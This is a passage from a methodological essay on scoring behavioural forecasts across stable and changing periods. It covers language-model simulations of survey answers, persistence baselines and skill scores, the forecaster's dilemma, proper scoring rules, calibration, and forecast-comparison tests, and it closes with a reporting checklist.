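None of this helped much in predicting individual ratings. The best use of personal information raised the share of pairs of answers ranked correctly by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general raised it by 1.11 points. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, personal information added 6 to 9 points. One likely reason for the difference is that a few choices reveal a lot about someone's attitude to risk, whereas a typical PRISM participant provided only six conversations for estimating how much each of a dozen features mattered to them.

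The ratings are also a weak form of revealed preference, because people lost nothing by giving a high or low score. Since the survey and the conversations were part of one study, comparing them does not show how priorities change over the years. Chen and colleagues cite a follow-up that brought back 530 of the participants after two years and found that training a model on one person's preferences was only marginally better than training it on everybody's.

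### Predicting answers about heating

A language model can predict survey answers well but still be of little use for predicting what people will buy. In *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025) used a survey in which 561 people in the United Kingdom made hypothetical choices about home heating. In one part, participants chose between a gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler and a heat pump, with different costs, subsidies and emissions. The other parts covered insulation and building work, and who would own and control the heating system.

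Wang and colleagues asked several language models to predict each person's choices. The best, DeepSeek-R1, was right 77% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. The person's earlier choices in the survey were the most useful information. Adding more facts about the household sometimes made the predictions worse. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet accurate enough for practical use, but all of them are now old and newer ones may do better.

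Nobody in the study bought a heating system, so the 77% measures agreement with stated preferences. Any hypothetical bias in the survey is part of the target, and a model that reproduced every answer would reproduce the bias too. A forecast of purchases has to allow for both kinds of error. Suppose a model predicts 77% of answers to a yes-or-no question about buying a heat pump, and 75% of people later do what they said. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the model is right about a purchase when both steps are right or both are wrong, which gives

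0.77 × 0.75 + 0.23 × 0.25 = 63.5%.

A model that predicted every answer correctly would raise this figure only to 75%. To go further, the forecaster would need records of what some respondents eventually installed.

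## How to report accuracy across stable and changing periods

The US Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were too low between 1970 and 1980 and then too high for two decades. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, uses this record to show how forecasting performance changes over time. Because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, an average over the whole period makes the forecasts look less biased than they were in either part. A percentage of correct predictions can also mislead, because many ordinary years outweigh one year in which the model failed. Reporting each kind of period separately avoids both problems, provided the analyst decides how to divide the periods before seeing the results.

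### Setting the rules before scoring

The analyst first sets a forecast date and gives the model only information that was available by then. This can exclude recent cases because their outcomes are not yet known. In the study by Duan and colleagues, the retailer built its churn model in September 2013 from customers who had first bought at least a year earlier. For a language model, the forecast date must also come after the training cutoff, or the training text may contain the answers.

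The next step is to sort the test periods into stable ones, where conditions match those of the training period, and changing ones, where they don't. For the retailer, the changing period could begin with the "buy one, get two free" promotion. That rule depends on something the firm did, so the analyst can apply it without knowing who churned or how well the model performed. For a model of bus travel, a month might count as changing if fares are more than 10% outside their range in the training data or a new line has opened. The rule can't include a drop in passenger numbers, because the model is predicting those numbers.

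Whether a month counts as stable or changing depends on when the model was trained. The lockdowns were a change for a model trained in 2019, and a later year without restrictions may count as stable again. The end of restrictions was the change for a model retrained during the lockdowns. Some months will fit neither group, and the analyst can report them as a third group instead of assigning them to one of the two after seeing the scores.

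### The forecaster's dilemma

Calling a period "changing" because people's behaviour turned out to be unusual favours forecasters who always predict something unusual. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this with a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, which accounts for a third of the variance, and random noise. The outcomes have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knows the predictable part, another always predicts the average, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to the predictable part every time.

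| Forecast | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Predictable part plus 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist has by far the largest error overall but the smallest error when only the highest outcomes count. Those outcomes average about 2.06. Since a third of the variance is predictable, a forecaster who knows the predictable part forecasts 0.69 on average in these cases and is too low by about 1.4. The extremist forecasts 3.19 and is too high by about 1.1. The good forecaster made no mistake, because nobody could have known beforehand that noise would push these outcomes so high.

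Lerch and colleagues point out that public discussion often judges forecasters only on the major events that happened. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, economists who had predicted it gained a reputation for superior skill, but someone who predicts a crash every year would also have been right. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. We can fairly ask how often a crash followed a forecast of one, because the forecaster chose when to make that forecast.

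Sorting by outcomes also biases the comparison against the persistence baseline. If a month counts as changing only when the share of people who drive moves by more than 5 percentage points, the baseline, which repeats the previous month's share, is wrong by more than 5 points in every changing month. A model could beat the baseline in those months without being able to predict change.

Unforeseeable conditions can cause a milder version of the dilemma. Suppose each month has a 5% chance of a lockdown, which cuts a clinic's visits from 100 a day to 60. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 60 = 98. In a lockdown, that forecast is wrong by 38, while a constant forecast of 60 is exactly right. An analyst can prevent this by giving every model the true conditions, as in a conditional forecast, so that a good model predicts 100 without a lockdown and 60 with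 one. If the forecasts have to be unconditional, the results for changing periods show how much an unforeseen change adds to the error, but analysts shouldn't use those results alone to choose the best forecaster.

### A worked example with four results

The table below is an invented example. A model predicts which of two options people will choose, and the persistence baseline repeats each person's previous choice or, for stated choices, their previous survey answer. Skill is the share of the baseline's errors that the model removes:

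skill = (model accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

A perfect model has a skill of 1, one that matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one that does worse than the baseline has a negative skill.

| Invented example | Model | Persistence | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual choices, stable periods | 82% | 78% | 0.18 |
| Actual choices, changing periods | 66% | 68% | −0.06 |
| Stated choices, stable periods | 86% | 80% | 0.30 |
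| Stated choices, changing periods | 81% | 77% | 0.17 |

For actual choices in changing periods, the model is less accurate than assuming that people will do what they did last time (persistence). Pooling results from stable and changing periods hides this. If 90% of the cases of actual choice come from stable periods, the model's overall accuracy is 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 66 = 80.4%, compared with 77% for persistence. The model's overall accuracy would remain higher until two-thirds of the cases came from changing periods. A planner who bought the model because of its overall accuracy would find that it does not help predict choices after a new railway opens.

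Survey data alone would also mislead an analyst into thinking that the model loses little accuracy when conditions change. Its accuracy falls by only 5 points between stable and changing periods when it predicts survey answers, but by 16 points when it predicts what people do.

Skill depends heavily on the baseline. A gain of 2 points gives a skill of 0.5 if the baseline is right 96% of the time, but only 0.05 if it is right 60% of the time, so readers need the accuracy of both the forecast and the baseline as well as the skill. A persistence baseline predicts that nobody will use a new option, so a forecast for a new railway needs a second baseline, such as the official forecast or the use of a similar line elsewhere.

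### An outdated model or a harder period

In the example, the model's accuracy for actual choices fell from 82% to 66%. To measure how much of this loss came from outdated training data, the analyst can add a model retrained on the new period, as Ji and colleagues did with insurance claims. Suppose the retrained model is right for 74% of people held out of its training data. Retraining would have recovered 8 of the 16 points. The other 8 points remain even with up-to-date data, and the persistence baseline also lost 10 points. The retrained model's skill would be (74 − 68)/32 = 0.19, about the same as the old model's skill in stable periods.

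Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, express this comparison as a ratio. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy in period τ of a model trained in period t, the temporal transfer ratio is

A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ),

or 66/74 = 0.89 in the example. It is the counterpart, for accuracy, of the transfer deterioration that Andrews and colleagues calculate from errors. Iovine and colleagues also define a stability horizon, the largest number of periods after training at which the ratio still reaches a chosen limit. This measure needs care around a temporary shock. A model that fails in 2020 and recovers in 2022 would have a horizon that extends to 2022, because only the last success counts. The limit matters too. In a test on satellite images, Iovine and colleagues set it at 0.6, which would accept a model with an accuracy of 48% where a retrained one achieves 80%.

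Comparing an old model with a retrained one can underestimate how much accuracy the old model has lost. A short crisis provides few training examples, so the retrained model may predict poorly, making the old model look less outdated than it is. The analyst should therefore report how many people and how many weeks of data the retrained model was trained on.

### Scoring probabilities

Accuracy treats a forecast of 51% and a forecast of 99% as the same prediction. Many models of choice produce probabilities, and planners use them, so a score should reward good ones. Suppose y is 1 if a person drives and 0 otherwise, and the model gives a probability p of driving. Two common scores, both of which are better when lower, are

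- the Brier score, (p − y)², and
- the log score, −ln p if the person drives and −ln(1 − p) if not.

Both are proper scores, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe. For the Brier score, this is easy to check. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p equals q. The absolute error |p − y| is not proper. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is lowest at p = 1 whenever q is above one-half, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 60% minimises their expected error by reporting 100%.

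The formula also separates two reasons why a score can get worse after a change. Suppose people repeated their previous choice 78% of the time in the training data, and a baseline assigns everyone a 78% chance of repeating. Its expected Brier score is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172. If the repeat rate then falls to 68%, the score rises to 0.10² + 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.228. A forecaster who knew only the new repeat rate would still score 0.218, so using the old rate adds only 0.010.

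The log score penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a person chooses an option that the model gave a probability of 1%, the log score is 4.6, and at 0.1% it is 6.9, but the Brier score is close to its maximum of 1 in both cases. At a probability of zero, the log score is infinite, which will happen if someone takes a new train that the model leaves out. An analyst who uses the log score must therefore decide in advance how to treat new options, for example by reserving a small probability for them.

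With more than two options, the log score and the Brier score also use different information. In *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance of choice models*, Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026) note that the log-likelihood depends only on the probability the model gave to the option each person chose. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the options. Suppose someone takes the train, and two models each gave the train a probability of 60%. One split the remaining 40% equally between the bus and the car, and the other gave it all to the bus. Their log scores are the same, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.32. With only two options, this version of the Brier score is twice as large as the one above, so a report has to state which version it uses.

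A proper score combines calibration and sharpness, which are worth examining separately. A model is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. A model that gives everyone the average probability can be calibrated, so a useful model must also be sharp, meaning that its probabilities differ clearly between cases. Calibration needs checking separately in stable and changing periods, because errors in the two can cancel out. Suppose that, among people given a 70% chance of driving, 72% drive in stable periods and 52% in changing ones. If 90% of the cases come from stable periods, the pooled share is 70%, and the model appears perfectly calibrated.

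Proper scores can also emphasise extreme outcomes without creating the forecaster's dilemma. Lerch and colleagues describe a score that compares the forecast probability of exceeding each high threshold with what happened in every case, including the ordinary ones. It therefore penalises the false alarms of a forecaster who always predicts extremes. In their simulation, this score was 0.018 for the forecaster who knew the predictable part of the outcome, 0.019 for the one who used the long-run average, and 0.575 for the one who always predicted extremes.

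### Shares, individuals and predicted change

Errors in predicting individual choices can cancel out in group shares, so Muñoz and colleagues recommend a probabilistic confusion matrix. It groups people by the option they chose and gives, for each group, the average probability the model assigned to every option. McFadden's table of BART riders and other commuters has this form. Muñoz and colleagues found that models with similar log-likelihoods could have substantially different matrices, so the matrix can show which options a model confuses when the log-likelihood doesn't.

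But a confusion matrix groups people by outcome, so an analyst can't use it alone to decide which model is better. For example, a model that gives everybody a 95% chance of switching from the car to the train will look excellent in the row for people who switched and terrible in the row for everyone else. A report that gives only the first row repeats the forecaster's dilemma at the level of individuals. The analyst can report both rows, along with how many of the people predicted to switch did so.

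For a group, the change needs its own score. Let Δ be the actual change in a share and Δ̂ the predicted change. Persistence predicts no change, so its error is |Δ|, and the skill in predicting change is

1 − |Δ̂ − Δ| / |Δ|.

If the share of train users rises by 6 points, a forecast of 4 points has a skill of 0.67 and a forecast of 12 has a skill of 0. Any forecast of more than double the actual change is worse than predicting no change, even though it gets the direction right. The formula is unstable when the actual change is close to zero, so with many changes it is better to add up the errors before dividing. For a policy, the analyst should report both this score and the error in the level, since the two can differ as much as they did for boys in the Mexican school grants.

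Correlation is a poor substitute for this score. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared the results of five experiments on people with results from simulated participants. In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the effects from the simulations with the most personal information had a correlation of 0.92 with the human effects. But the simulations overstated the size of the effects by a median factor of 4.9, so a forecast of zero would have been closer to the size of a typical effect. A forecaster could still use them to guess which of several messages would have the largest effect, though the evidence comes from only five experiments.

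### People's own consistency as a ceiling

People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so even a very good model will not predict every answer. Park and colleagues measured this consistency in 1,052 American adults. After a two-hour interview (approximately) with an AI interviewer, each participant completed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey and the games. The table compares their consistency with the accuracy of a language model told to answer as each person. The survey column shows the share of answers that matched, and the games column shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

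| Prediction | Survey answers matched | Error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice in each game | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Some researchers divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency. This gives 72.8/79.5 = 92% for the model with the most information, but it also gives 76% for the model that had only demographic facts and barely beat the most common answer. Measuring the distance from the baseline to the ceiling is more informative:

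(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 67%.

On this scale, the model with only demographic facts scores 5%. In the games, where people had money at stake, more personal information did not improve accuracy, and none of the simulations was clearly better than predicting the average choice. This is another reason to report stated and actual choices separately.

People's consistency with their own earlier answers is not a strict ceiling on a model's accuracy. Suppose a person gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B otherwise, at random. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, but a model that always predicts A is right 90% of the time. The same is true of correlations. For survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.76. If the inconsistency is random, a perfect measure of people's underlying opinions could correlate with their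 answers on one occasion at up to √0.76 = 0.87. The best simulation's correlation was 0.64, or 0.74 after a correction for inconsistency in both the people and the model. On the other hand, people may remember what they said two weeks earlier, which would make them seem more consistent than they are.

The retest is also a persistence baseline for anyone who already has a person's answer to a question. Repeating that answer would have been right 79.5% of the time two weeks later, more often than any of the simulations. Park and colleagues withheld those answers because they wanted to predict responses to questions nobody had asked yet. A researcher who wants to know how the same people will answer the same question next year should compare the model's accuracy with the accuracy of repeating their previous answers.

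The interval between the two surveys also matters. Answers that differ after two weeks mostly reflect random inconsistency, whereas those that differ after a year also reflect real changes of opinion. To separate the two, a researcher can run a two-week retest in each period. If people give the same answer 80% of the time within each period but only 70% of the time between periods, their answers have changed but are no noisier than before. Existing panels sometimes allow this comparison. For example, the 2,058 Americans whose twins Zhang and Ma built had repeated all 17 tasks in a later wave.

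### Counting shocks as well as people

In the invented example, the model was 2 points behind persistence in changing periods. Suppose this figure comes from four separate shocks with 10,000 people each, and that in each shock the model's accuracy minus that of persistence was

−12, +3, +5 and −4 points.

Each shock counts as one observation, just as a single year of health records does. The four results have a standard deviation of 7.7 points, which gives a standard error of 3.9 and, with so few observations, a 95% confidence interval from about −14 to +10. Treating all 40,000 people as independent would make the result look much more precise than it is. If exactly one of the two forecasts is right for 20% of people, the standard error would be √(0.2/40,000), or about 0.2 points, and the interval would run from −2.4 to −1.6.

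A planner concerned with the next shock needs the wide interval. The model's average deficit is due entirely to the first shock, without which the model would have been ahead by an average of 1.3 points. With only four shocks, a report should give the result for each so that readers can judge which shock most resembles the change they expect.

Twenty-four monthly scores from the pandemic are mostly repeated measurements of one shock, so the analyst should treat them as one group when calculating uncertainty. The same applies to scores from 50 regions under the same national lockdown, although differences between the regions may show which local conditions matter.

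Duan and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result as well as the average. The worst result is useful for planning, but it depends on how many periods the analyst tested and how many people were in each. The lowest of 50 monthly scores will usually be lower than the lowest of five, even if the model is equally good throughout, and a month with few people can be the worst by chance.

### What tests of changing performance can show

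Economists have developed several formal tests for comparing forecasts over time. The best known is the Diebold–Mariano test. Let d_t be the difference between two forecasts' losses in period t, d̄ its average over T periods, and σ̂ an estimate of its standard deviation that allows for links between neighbouring periods. The test statistic is

√T × d̄ / σ̂,

and values beyond about ±2 are evidence that one forecast is better on average. If one forecast is better in some years and the other in the rest, the differences can cancel, and the test may find nothing.

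Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, therefore proposed tests of relative performance over time. Their fluctuation test calculates a similar statistic within a window that moves through the data, then takes the largest value. With many windows, some values will be large by chance, so the test uses a stricter threshold than ±2. A related test checks for a single date at which the better forecast became the worse one.

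These methods work best when performance changes for a substantial part of the data. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, show that they can miss a short, violent shock. Suppose the loss difference is about zero in every quarter except one, when it is a huge number D. The average is then D/T. But the shock also inflates the standard deviation, to about D/√T, so the test statistic is

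√T × (D/T) / (D/√T) = 1.

The statistic stays near 1 however large D is, far below the level that counts as evidence. Iacone and colleagues found this problem in forecasts of American GDP. Both kinds of test suggested that professional forecasters were more accurate than a forecast of no growth, but only when the pandemic quarters were left out.

Iacone and colleagues advise analysts not to pool crisis quarters with the rest. But leaving the crisis out would be a mistake, since it may be what readers most want to know about. When the date of the shock is known, Iacone and colleagues suggest comparing the difference between the two forecasts' losses in that quarter with the differences in ordinary quarters. With 40 ordinary quarters, the shock quarter's difference would be the furthest from the average only about once in 41 times if nothing had changed. A difference that extreme shows that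 the forecasts' relative performance was unusual in that quarter, but not which forecaster will do better in the next crisis.

Other tests examine a single model. In *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, Perron and Yamamoto (2018) adapt standard tests for structural change to check whether a model's past losses changed over time. They recommend estimating the model only once, because re-estimating it repeatedly brings in data from after the change and makes the change harder to detect.

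It might seem more direct to test whether the model's parameters have changed. Rossi explains why this is a different question. Suppose y = βx + ε, where x has an average of zero, and a forecaster always predicts zero. The expected squared error is

β² × (variance of x) + (variance of ε).

If β doubles from 1 to 2 while the variance of x falls from 4 to 1, the first term stays at 4. People respond differently to x, but the forecast is no worse. Since covariate shift can also raise the error while β stays the same, a break in the parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy.

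None of these tests identifies the cause of a change, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that performance was stable. With two or three shocks, even a serious loss of accuracy may not be statistically significant, so the size of the loss matters more than the test result.

### A reporting checklist

- State the forecast date, the latest data the model used, and whether it was given the true future conditions.
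- Publish the rule that separates stable from changing periods, and base it on conditions, never on outcomes or errors.
- Give separate results for stable and changing periods, and for stated and actual choices, with the number of cases in each.
- Put the persistence baseline and the skill score next to every accuracy figure.
- Add a model retrained on the new period, tested on people it has not seen, and say how much data it had.
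- For probabilities, report a proper score and check calibration within each kind of period.
- Report errors for individuals, for group shares and for the predicted change.
- Where people can answer twice, give their own consistency and the time between the two answers.
- Count the independent shocks, list the result for each, and calculate uncertainty across them.
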